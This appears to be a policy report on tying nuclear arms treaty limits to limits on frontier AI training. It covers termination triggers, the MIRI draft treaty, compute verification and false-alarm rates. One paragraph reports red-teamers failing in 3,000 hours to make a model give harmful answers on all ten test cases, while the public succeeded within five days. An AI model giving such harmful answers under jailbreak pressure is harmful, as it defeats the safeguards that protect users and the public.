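Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the compute a developer may use to train an AI system. No party can switch off another's AI, so states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. In Finke's terms, a relaxation condition is an event that raises the cap, and a termination condition is one that permanently ends the agreement. Most of these conditions lift limits on AI because the danger has fallen, whereas a termination trigger in a nuclear treaty would lift limits on warheads because the danger had risen.

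Finke judges each condition by four criteria and considers accuracy the most important, followed by the others in the order given here. Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves each state. Verifiability is how easily all parties can tell that it has been met. Precedent is whether earlier treaties offer a successful example.

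| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limits | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed period expires | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state leaves because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI-related incidents are absent | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
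| Safety research and preparedness have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later decision sets the condition | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety research gets the best score for accuracy, but an example in the paper shows how hard that progress is to measure. Developers paid testers to make an AI system produce harmful answers. After about 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases. The developers then opened the system to the public, and within five days several people succeeded on all ten. Governments that had relaxed their limits after the first test would have acted too early.

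The high verifiability score for an absence of incidents looks generous. Finke acknowledges that it can be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused an incident, and that someone who wanted the limits to continue could stage one. A state that wanted to escape a nuclear limit could manipulate a termination trigger in the same way.

The "extraordinary events" clause, standard in nuclear treaties, scores lowest on accuracy and verifiability but high on sovereignty. Finke nevertheless includes one and sets the notice period at four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the members would have time to leave and stay ahead.

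Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years while a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions by then, they can extend the agreement for two years or end it. This favours whichever government most wants the limits to end, because it can reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

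The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, has written a full treaty text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs, and sets these limits:

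- It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ceiling is 10²³.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who must first see the code and data.
- Within 120 days, each state must move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspection.
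- States must also stop research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips.

A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, an Executive Council can order an inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions or demand that the state give up hardware.

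The council's only initial members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. But the draft lets any party with "credible evidence" of a serious violation take "protective actions" as a last resort, including sabotage and military strikes on data centres. The other parties promise not to retaliate. This is dangerous between two nuclear powers, because either can obstruct the peaceful procedure and the remaining remedy could start a war.

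The draft lets a party withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but during that year the party must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After withdrawing, it could still face protective actions. Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for such requirements. A state determined to build superintelligence would probably refuse to meet them, and the other parties would then have to decide whether to use force.

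A nuclear treaty could not adopt the draft's numbers unchanged. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, so a trigger at that level would already be met when the treaty took effect. A higher threshold would allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, after five years a training run at the threshold would produce a model that would have needed 243 times as much computation when the treaty began. After 15 years, the length of START I, the factor would be about 14 million.

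The MIRI draft deals with this by restricting research and letting a technical body lower the thresholds at short notice. If a nuclear treaty did the same, technical officials could change when a country loses its protection against a rival's build-up. Legislatures that had ratified the original thresholds would probably object.

### Assets that lock after an attack

Another approach is to penalise only the state that breaks its promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a future in which other countries fear that advanced AI will make the United States powerful enough to destroy them, and so might attack first. To reassure them, the United States could promise not to use AI that way, but the promise would be believable only if an aggressive American government would lose more than it could gain by breaking it.

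Under a mechanism called automatic degradation, important American assets would lock or destroy themselves if monitoring detected an American first strike. "First strike" here means any pre-emptive attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation, with or without nuclear weapons. Building a more powerful AI would therefore not trigger the mechanism.

Another suggestion is escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. For example, the United States could place AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips after a violation. A powerful enough United States might take them back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the victim of the violation at the same time.

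The MIRI draft mentions a related option for states that worry about withdrawals. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either government permanently shut down the other's clusters.

These penalties resemble a corporate poison pill more closely than the end of a warhead limit does, because the harm falls mainly on the violator. They also create a new danger, because a switch meant to punish a violation in peacetime could disable a rival's data centres at the start of a war, and a false report could trigger an automatic lock. A government would therefore keep anything it needed for its defence out of the lock's reach, and the threat of losing its remaining assets might not deter it from violating the agreement.

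Patell and Guest call the mechanisms speculative. They think Washington is very unlikely to accept them today and say it is far from obvious that it should. The closest nuclear precedent they mention is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents anyone from firing a weapon without authorisation. The lock constrains individual officers but leaves the government that installed it able to use the weapon.

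### Triggers in past treaties

Existing treaties provide few models for these clauses. Finke examined nine agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most only explain how a state can leave. Russia's law ratifying START II came closer by naming American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as a ground for leaving, but only Russia had adopted that condition.

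In *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, Schwab compares trigger mechanisms directly. The study asks whether nuclear agreements have a distinctive design and whether it could transfer to AI. It came out of a two-day online research sprint on arms control and AI that the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University held in April 2026. The sample consists of agreements on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons since 1963 that at least one of the United States, Russia and China has signed, and excludes unilateral pledges.

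These criteria suit a question about great powers, but they exclude the naval treaties of the 1920s and all purely conventional arms control. The centre's database is much broader, and another analysis of it covers 128 agreements dating back to 1817. Schwab's summary does not give the size of the final sample or the results.

It also does not define "trigger", which has more than one meaning in this field. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Trust but Quantify*, by another team at the sprint, scored 31 agreements partly on whether inspections are automatic or happen only on request. An inspection trigger produces evidence, while a termination trigger removes limits, so even if inspection triggers were common in nuclear treaties, that would not show that governments accept termination triggers.

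### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration written for this report and does not come from any government or published proposal. It assumes a treaty between two states, A and B, with New START's limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

1. Neither party trains an AI system with more than T operations, and each prevents companies under its jurisdiction from doing so. The parties set T above the largest training run completed before signature and review it every year.
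2. A party that suspects a breach shows the other its evidence, which must come from at least two independent kinds of source. The accused party replies within five days.
3. If the reply does not settle the matter, a panel decides by majority within 30 days whether there is clear and convincing evidence of a breach. Each party appoints two members, and the chair comes from a third country.
4. If the panel finds a breach, the parties consult for 60 days. The matter ends there if the responsible party stops the training and places any finished model under seal.
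5. Otherwise, the injured party may exceed its limits on deployed warheads, missiles and bombers by up to 10 per cent. Inspections, data exchanges and missile-launch notices continue.
6. If the breach continues for a year after the panel's finding, the injured party may end the treaty on six months' notice.
7. Once the panel confirms that the breach has ended, the injured party returns to the original limits within six months.

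The draft defines the prohibited act by a number of operations because the parties can at least specify that in advance. A limit on dangerous abilities, such as finding missile submarines, would relate more closely to nuclear weapons. But nobody has a reliable way to measure such abilities, and a government would not let a rival test its military software.

The rule requiring two independent kinds of evidence keeps a single faulty sensor or forged document from triggering the process. Whether both kinds would be available depends on the methods of verification.

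Paragraph 3 would be the hardest to negotiate because nuclear powers are used to judging for themselves when their supreme interests are in danger, and here a single foreign expert could cast the deciding vote. If each side judged alone instead, it could invent a breach, and if both had to agree, the accused could block the finding, as in the MIRI draft.

If the panel takes its full 30 days, State B cannot add a warhead until 95 days after presenting its evidence, and cannot use this clause to leave for about 19 months. The first step would allow it 1,705 warheads and 770 missiles and bombers. Keeping the inspections would let State A see that B had added only 155 warheads. New START, by contrast, had limits but no inspections after 2023.

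Restoration works better for the nuclear side of the bargain than for the AI side. Inspectors can watch State B remove warheads from its missiles, but if State A seals one copy of a model, the panel would struggle to confirm that no others exist.

### Three events that would test it

**A private laboratory crosses the threshold.** A company in State A finishes a training run at 1.2 times T before its government finds out. State A is in breach because paragraph 1 requires it to prevent such runs. If the clause covered only runs that a government knowingly allowed, governments would have a reason not to look for them. The 60 days of consultation give State A time to seal the model and punish the company. If it does both, the nuclear limits stay in place.

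The clause still lets a company influence national security, since one commercial decision could lead to more warheads pointed at the company's own country. The company might also have enough political support to stop the government from sealing a valuable model. The MIRI draft would handle this better because inspectors must approve a large training run before it starts. A nuclear treaty could copy that rule, but it would then need a system for inspecting AI companies as well as missile bases.

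**A model is stolen.** A laboratory in State A lawfully trains a model just below the threshold, and State B's intelligence service copies it. State B now has a model it might have needed years to build, but it has not trained anything, so the clause does not apply. If the laboratory had crossed the threshold, State A would be in breach, and State B could demand extra warheads in response, even though it already had the model.

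Banning possession of any model above the threshold would cover the second case on paper. But running a stolen model takes far less computation than training one, and Scher and colleagues consider it much harder to check what an existing model is doing than whether someone is training a new one. A third country could also put State B in breach by planting a copy on its computers. It would be better to address theft with a separate duty to report it quickly and a rule that a state holding a stolen model cannot invoke the clause over that model, neither of which would make theft a reason to build more warheads.

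**A party invokes the clause in order to leave.** State B wants a larger arsenal and accuses State A of a secret training run. State B would have to convince a panel with evidence, and even then it could at first add only 10 per cent more weapons while inspections continued. The ordinary withdrawal clause would be quicker, so the illustrative clause is a poor excuse for leaving. State B might still make the accusation so that it could blame State A for the treaty's collapse. If the panel rejected the accusation, State B could call the panel biased and withdraw anyway.

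State B could also break the AI limit in the hope that State A responds by adding warheads. Once State A had 1,705 warheads, State B would demand the same number, even though the clause releases only the injured party. State A can avoid this by choosing not to suspend, which is one reason to make the suspension optional.

### Compared with an ordinary withdrawal clause

| | START I | Finke's proposal | MIRI draft | Illustrative clause |
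|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agreement limits | Nuclear forces | AI training | AI training, chips and research | Nuclear forces and AI training |
| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events | An AI breach that lasts a year |
| Who judges | The departing state | The departing state | The departing state | A panel with a neutral chair |
| Notice | 6 months | 4 months | 12 months | 6 months, after at least a year of continued breach |
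| Step short of leaving | None in the withdrawal clause | None in the withdrawal clause | None in the withdrawal clause | 10 per cent above the limits |

A nuclear treaty would almost certainly keep its ordinary withdrawal clause even if the parties added an AI trigger. That clause already covers AI, because a government that believes its rival's AI threatens its deterrent can call this an extraordinary event. The trigger would add a fixed procedure, a limited response and a way to return to the treaty's terms, but it would not give a state any new power to leave.

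Without either clause, a state would have a weak legal case for leaving. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties had not foreseen it. The change must also have removed an essential basis of their consent and radically transformed their remaining obligations. Governments that discuss AI and nuclear weapons at the same summits could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen the effects of AI.

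A simpler option would be a unilateral statement like Moscow's in 1991. Each government could declare at signing that it would regard a specified AI development as an extraordinary event. This would need no panel or agreed threshold, but it would not allow the smaller step of exceeding the limits by 10 per cent.

### Whether the penalty is credible

Suspending nuclear limits harms both sides, so State A may doubt that State B would do it. Suppose A would gain 30 units from crossing the AI threshold and lose 40 if the nuclear limits were suspended. The threat deters A only if A thinks B is more than 75 per cent likely to carry it out. If B would also lose 40 from suspension, and would gain only 10 from having more weapons and a reputation for firmness, A can expect B to protest and keep the treaty.

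State B's threat to end the nuclear limits if state A breaks the AI limit is more believable if B cares little about the nuclear limits, but B is then also the one most likely to look for a pretext to end them. If A cares little about the nuclear limits, losing them is no penalty, as Russia found when it made START II depend on the ABM Treaty. Full termination therefore deters best when A values the nuclear limits highly and B does not. If both valued them, the threat would be hard to make believable.

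A partial suspension is easier to carry out but deters less. If exceeding the limits by 10 per cent harms each side a tenth as much as losing them, A loses 4 units and still gains 30 from crossing the threshold. Patell and Guest argue that the gains from powerful AI could also become so large that penalties that look severe today would seem trivial. Their argument concerns American promises of restraint, but it applies equally to a state weighing an AI breakthrough against a warhead limit.

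The threat becomes more credible when suspending a limit repairs the damage the breach has done. Suppose B has the 100 mobile launchers from the earlier example, and A's new AI raises its chance of destroying each one from 0.9 to 0.95. The expected number of survivors falls from 10 to 5. A 10 per cent increase in launchers would raise it only to 5.5, and B would need 200 launchers to get back to 10. But if the treaty had banned decoys to make counting easier, B could ask for that ban to lapse. If B then deployed 100 convincing decoys and A could strike only 100 targets, more than 50 launchers would survive on average.

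State B would want those decoys for its own protection, so A would have little reason to doubt that B would deploy them. The decoys would also disadvantage A by making B's launchers harder to count. But this works only if the prohibited AI helps to find launchers. If a company merely exceeds a general limit on training, neither government may know whether the new model threatens the other's missiles, and extra launchers or decoys might not protect against anything.

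## What verification of an AI condition would require

A state's ability to gather the two kinds of evidence that the illustrative clause requires depends on what inspectors can see. New START's inspectors could visit a base and count the warheads on a missile. The INF Treaty posed a harder problem, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside. But they carried different warhead loads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

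Inspectors cannot measure what an AI model is able to do by pointing an instrument at the computer that runs it. Researchers try to infer a model's abilities from its internal structure, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. The owner can also replace the model file after the inspectors leave. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, say that AI may matter most through the systems it changes, which leaves inspectors no separate object to count.

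### Human control of nuclear launch

Inspectors could check the human-control pledge in three ways. They could read launch procedures and confirm that a named person has to approve each step. They could watch an exercise in which a simulated order travels from a leader's office to a missile crew. Or they could examine the equipment and confirm that no cable or radio link connects a computer running AI to the system that transmits launch orders.

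Physical separation would give the strongest evidence because inspectors could check the hardware itself. Procedures show only how a government says it would act, and exercises show only how it acted that day. A system like Russia's Perimeter could stay off during every exercise and be switched on in a crisis. But even when checking for physical separation, inspectors could easily miss a hidden link in a network as large as the American one, and technicians could reconnect a cable after the visit.

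Separation would not protect a leader from bad advice. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, argues that decision-makers must at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and keep the authority to decide. Inspectors could confirm that a warning screen labels AI-generated assessments, but not that a president with only minutes to decide would question one.

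These inspections would expose some of the most sensitive information a nuclear power has. A rival that learned how orders travel, how long they take and who takes over if the leaders die would know where to strike first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study of nuclear safety cooperation which found that the more complex a technology is, the more trust two countries need before they share it, because sharing exposes sensitive details. An American or Chinese government would therefore probably offer a demonstration at a site of its own choosing, which would prove little about the other sites.

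Whether a state would reveal that it had broken the pledge depends partly on its motive. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a state can make a nuclear threat more believable by automating the launch, but this works only if the rival knows about the system. A government that automates because it fears losing its leaders in a first strike has less need to announce it, and inspectors would probably not find out.

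### Attacks on nuclear command and AI-enabled weapons

A ban on AI attacks against nuclear command would give inspectors almost nothing to examine before an attack. Software for breaking into a network can be used for both spying and sabotage, and a government would not show it to a rival. The ban could support an inquiry after an intrusion, but the evidence would come from the victim's own records. To prove its case, the victim would have to reveal which network the attackers had entered and how it had noticed them. The attacker could hide its role by working through computers in a third country. If the rule required only that a human start the attack, the attacker could also produce an officer who said he had done so.

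Inspectors can count AI-enabled weapons, but a count doesn't show how autonomous they are. Suppose a treaty allowed drones that attack only on a human order and banned drones that choose their own targets. Inspectors could jam a drone's radio link during a test and see whether it broke off its attack. But the owner could install software that complies with the treaty for the test and replace it afterwards. A realistic test would also show the rival which targets the drone recognises and how to fool it.

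Negotiators could avoid this problem by limiting physical equipment that is useful for a specific mission, however autonomous it is. Examples include underwater drones with enough endurance to follow a submarine and radar satellites that pass over missile bases. Satellites are fairly easy to count, but underwater drones are not, and oceanographers and oil companies use them too. Advance notice of exercises would reveal less. The European Leadership Network suggests revisiting notification arrangements for exercises that involve autonomous systems or systems with both nuclear and conventional roles.

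### Frontier AI: what inspectors can check now

Limits on frontier AI are the kind inspectors can most easily check, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them and a great deal of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling this hardware. Some work now, others need engineering or basic research, and a few are speculative. The table gives the paper's ratings for the methods most relevant to a treaty.

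| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to declared data centres | Which chips are there | Misses undeclared sites | Available now |
| Power and heat monitoring | That a large cluster exists, and its rough size | Cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing | Available now for rough detection |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Chip-hours and network use by customer | Leaves out machines that companies or governments run for themselves | Available now |
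| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Depends on honest registration | Needs engineering |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Misses chips in transit or switched off | Needs engineering |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations each chip has performed | Requires new or modified chips | Research |
| Training records that inspectors can replay | Which computation produced a model | No secure and efficient method yet | Research |
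| Approval codes that every government must supply before a run | That all parties consented | No prototype | Speculative |

The verification methods a treaty would most need are the least developed. Limiting the size of training runs requires a count of operations, which an outside observer cannot get from a power meter. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters that count operations, and that it would take another four years for enough chips with these meters to be in use. A treaty signed in 2027 might not have them until 2035.

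Inspectors can compare the serial numbers in a data centre with a declared list, but serial numbers can be copied. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of shipping real servers to China and showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. Inspectors therefore need to switch machines on and verify each chip's identity with a cryptographic key, which modern AI chips allow.

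Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send in particular chips, chosen at random, within 24 to 48 hours. If a company had secretly moved a tenth of its 10,000 chips, thirty random requests would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If it had moved only one in a hundred, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. The method tests whether the chips are where they should be, but it doesn't reveal what they have been computing.

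A trusted server can estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a challenge that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the signal travels both ways between a server in Singapore and a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, too close to be in mainland China. The chip's owner can slow the reply to obscure its position, or use unusually fast private lines to make it seem nearer than it is if the estimate assumes ordinary internet speeds. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own.

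In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. The checks would help Washington enforce its export controls, but a treaty would also have to cover American chips in the United States and Chinese chips in China.

To let inspectors verify a training run, a developer would save copies of the model at intervals and record the data used between them. Inspectors could repeat a short stretch of the computation and check that it produced the next saved copy. If the chips also kept a tamper-proof log, inspectors could sample a few chips and look for work that matched no declared run. Repeating the computation exposes the model and its data, so one proposal would repeat it on computers that both governments trust. Nobody has yet shown that this can be both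 secure and efficient.

Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Weather simulations, for example, also use large computers for long periods. In tests where nobody was trying to fool it, software that also examined network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. To make training easier to distinguish from other work, Scher and colleagues propose slowing the connections between chips, so that a data centre could run existing models but would struggle to train a large new one. However, developers are learning to train over slow connections and have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet links.

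A party could exploit the definition of a training run. It could improve an existing model through many small runs, each below the threshold, or train a new model on the outputs of a large older one. It could also give a finished model more computing time on each problem, which makes it more capable without new training.

### The secrets in a data centre

The same building may hold a commercial chatbot, an intelligence agency's software and a military planning system. Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that inspectors who check one training run could learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. Even a monthly certificate showing only that a laboratory stayed below the limit could reveal the pace of its experiments when combined with satellite images and hiring data. A rival could also store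 today's records and analyse them years later with better AI.

Daley expects this to create a feedback loop. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which makes its rival less certain that the government is complying. The rival then demands more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Daley proposes designing the monitoring so that the inspected side can check exactly what information leaves the building. Researchers have tested this on a few small tasks, but not against a national intelligence service.

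Inspections of declared sites would also miss secret ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, relied heavily on such visits in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's clandestine weapons programme. It later began to use a wider range of information about each country. An AI treaty would need satellites and trade records to search for undeclared data centres, neither of which requires permission to enter a building. Chips scattered through ordinary offices would be much harder to find than data centres.

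### Why the time to respond shrinks

States that observe a pause in AI development still become better able to break it, which is not true of a warhead limit. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that stop making their AI more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower begins six months behind the leader. Both keep adding chips to serve ordinary customers, and computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles research speed, so each country's potential research speed doubles every year.

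If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, twice its six-month lag. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but it has less left to copy as it gets closer. If it waits and cheats later, it starts from the same level with more chips.

| Month in which cheating starts | Months needed to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter it (expected findings per month) |
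|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The last column comes from a simple bargain. Each country receives 2.5 units if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. A cheater caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating yields 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) on average. This falls to 2.5, the same as complying, when *p* is about 32 per cent.

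If monitors make findings at random at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance of at least one in *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Keeping that chance at 32 per cent requires more monitoring as the time available shrinks. In the example, neither country would pay for more than 0.056 findings a month, because the cost would then exceed the benefit of cooperating. The agreement reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when catching up takes 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it would prevent cooperation from starting.

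A fixed deadline for inspectors to discover cheating becomes less useful over time. Inspectors who take ten months to discover it would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but by month 12 they would discover it only after the follower had caught up. Any delay between discovery and response also shortens the agreement. A two-month delay moves its end from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The illustrative clause requires up to 95 days of replies, hearings and consultations, and on Gan's figures a delay that long would move the end to about month seven.

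Similar rivals have even less time. A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader, and learns nothing from it catches up 4.4 months after the start. At the original monitoring cost, the two could not reach an agreement.

The dates depend on Gan's illustrative inputs, so they are not forecasts. The model also assumes that briefly passing the leader's frozen level is decisive. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheats from the start passes that level, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first after the pause ends. In the model, monitoring costs money but exposes no secrets, and inspectors never make false accusations.

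The direction of the result is more reliable, because it depends only on usable computing power continuing to grow during the pause. Negotiators could slow that growth by also capping the number of chips, but the cap would restrict the data centres that serve ordinary customers. Without a cap, a detection standard that satisfied both countries at signature could become inadequate within two years, whereas New START was in force for fifteen years.

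### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban negotiations of 1958 to 1963 show how governments argue over a standard of detection. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to stop nuclear tests, and they could detect explosions in the air or the ocean from outside another country's borders. Underground tests were harder to identify because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes an expert estimate that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year in the world's continental areas might look the same as deep explosions of about five kilotons. To investigate each one, an inspection team would have had to search 40 to 80 square miles.

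The two sides then bargained over how many of these events to inspect. In 1960 the United States suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to a chronology in Time. Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". According to the Arms Control Association, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962 that he would again accept inspections, and Moscow set a maximum of two or three a year. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, but neither side moved further.

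Suppose 20 unexplained events occurred on Soviet territory in a year and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors choosing among them at random would have a 15 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 35 per cent chance with seven. Whether either chance was enough depended on how much Moscow would gain from a secret test and how much it would lose if inspectors found one, neither of which seismologists could determine.

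American officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Harvard Crimson thought seismology had improved enough by March 1963 to make Washington's insistence on inspections look unwarranted. Opponents of a ban could still point out that a government could muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a very large cavern. Daley notes that the method's practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents stressed the assumptions that made cheating easy, while supporters focused on how hard the method would be to carry out.

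AI offers many more possibilities of this kind. A senator or a general could ask whether inspectors would notice a training run split among 50 small data centres, and then demand proof that they would never miss one. The question is legitimate, but the demand becomes a wrecking condition if it goes beyond what any inspection can deliver or the other side will permit. Daley warns of "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

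The three governments finally removed the need for inspections on each other's territory by leaving underground tests out of the treaty of August 1963, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Underground testing continued for decades. The AI equivalent would be to limit something visible from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres, and leave existing ones alone. A government could check this with its own satellites, but the limit would not stop anyone from training a better model on chips already installed.

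Another option is to begin with weak inspections and strengthen them later. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, recommends an incomplete system with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. Joint tests could begin before a treaty, as they did when scientists from many countries spent two decades testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is developing too fast for that and proposes short rounds of testing, which governments or private experts could start without an agreement.

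### A false-alarm calculation

The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody knows the real error rates. Suppose a state has a 5 per cent chance of violating an AI limit in any year. Its rival's monitoring system detects 80 per cent of violations, but also reports a violation in 10 per cent of the years in which the state complies.

In 1,000 such years, the state would violate the limit in 50, and the system would correctly report 40 of these. It would also raise a false alarm in 95 of the 950 compliant years. Although the system would catch four violations in five, only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, would be real, because compliance is so much more common than cheating.

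If a monitoring system has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, there is a 65 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over ten years of compliance (1 − 0.9^10). If both states comply and each monitors the other with a similar system, the chance rises to 88 per cent. An automatic trigger that ended a warhead limit at the first alarm would therefore probably destroy the treaty within a decade, even if nobody had broken it.

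A second source of evidence changes these figures a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the table, each source is assumed to have the same error rates as the original system.

| What ends the warhead limit | Violations detected | False alarms per compliant year | Share of alarms that are real | At least one false alarm in ten compliant years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source reports a violation | 80% | 10% | 30% | 65% |
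| Two independent sources both report it | 64% | 1% | 77% | 10% |
| Both report it, but they share half their false alarms | 64% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Either of two independent sources reports it | 96% | 19% | 21% | 88% |

Requiring both sources makes a false termination much less likely, but it lets more than a third of violations pass in a given year. The benefit also depends on the sources being independent. A weather simulation might look like AI training in both power readings and heat images of the same data centre, because both measure energy use. An on-site check of what the chips are computing would be less likely to repeat the error. Two intelligence agencies that rely on the same informant would not be independent at all.

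Governments would also disagree about what an alarm means. If State B believes that State A cheats in one year out of five, it will see a 67 per cent chance that a single-source alarm is real. A neutral state that expects A to cheat once in a hundred years will see a 7 per cent chance. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same instrument reading. A panel with a neutral chair would therefore have to agree on how likely A is to cheat, as well as on how reliable the sensors are.

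A safer treaty would let one alarm start an inspection but require separate confirmation before any warhead limit changed. Confirmation takes time, and in Gan's model, after two years of a pause, the state being cheated would have less than six months to detect the cheating, confirm it and respond. If it waits for a second source, it may learn the truth after the rival has caught up, but if it acts on the first alarm, at the error rates used here, it will more often than not be giving up a nuclear limit that its rival has kept.

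## Link, separate or refuse: the arguments tested against the cases

Some scholars and officials want AI and nuclear weapons in the same talks. Others would keep the two apart, begin where they overlap, or refuse to negotiate limits on AI at all. A government might accept the risk of false alarms about AI if it could not get a nuclear limit any other way.

### Bargaining over both together

Daryl Kimball comes closest to arguing for a joint negotiation. He writes that AI and nuclear war "can no longer be understood or governed in isolation". In a speech at an assembly of Nobel laureates near Rome in July 2026, he noted that the assembly's mission statement used almost the same words. He argues that AI leaves commanders less time to think and may give them a misleading list of options, so talks about warheads alone would miss part of the danger. He wants military officials to report regularly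 on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. He also wants new caps on arsenals, but he does not make them depend on AI limits.

No known proposal would trade warheads directly for limits on AI, so the case for such a trade rests on the general logic of package deals. Suppose state A leads in AI that could find state B's missile launchers, and B is enlarging its arsenal. A nuclear deal would cap B's arsenal, and an AI deal would limit A's systems for finding launchers.

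| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deal alone | +3 | −1 |
| AI deal alone | −1 | +3 |
| Both deals | +2 | +2 |

Each deal fails alone because one side would lose by signing it. Together they leave both sides better off.

The package works only if B can trust A to keep the AI limit. If A secretly kept the prohibited systems, B would have capped its arsenal just when it needed more launchers. If that outcome is worth −4 to B, B should refuse the package when it thinks the chance of A cheating is more than one in three. Within A, military planners would welcome the cap on B's arsenal, but AI companies would lose from the AI limit and could lobby against the deal.

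David Cooper, who once directed strategic arms control policy at the Pentagon, thinks Washington first has to give Russia and China a reason to bargain, because they gain little from limits while they are the only ones building up. In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?*, Cooper (2025) compares Washington's repeated appeals for arms control to telling a buyer's agent that you are desperate to sell your house. He recommends that the United States put 25 to 50 more warheads on its existing missiles while proposing equal limits for all three countries at or below the current American level.

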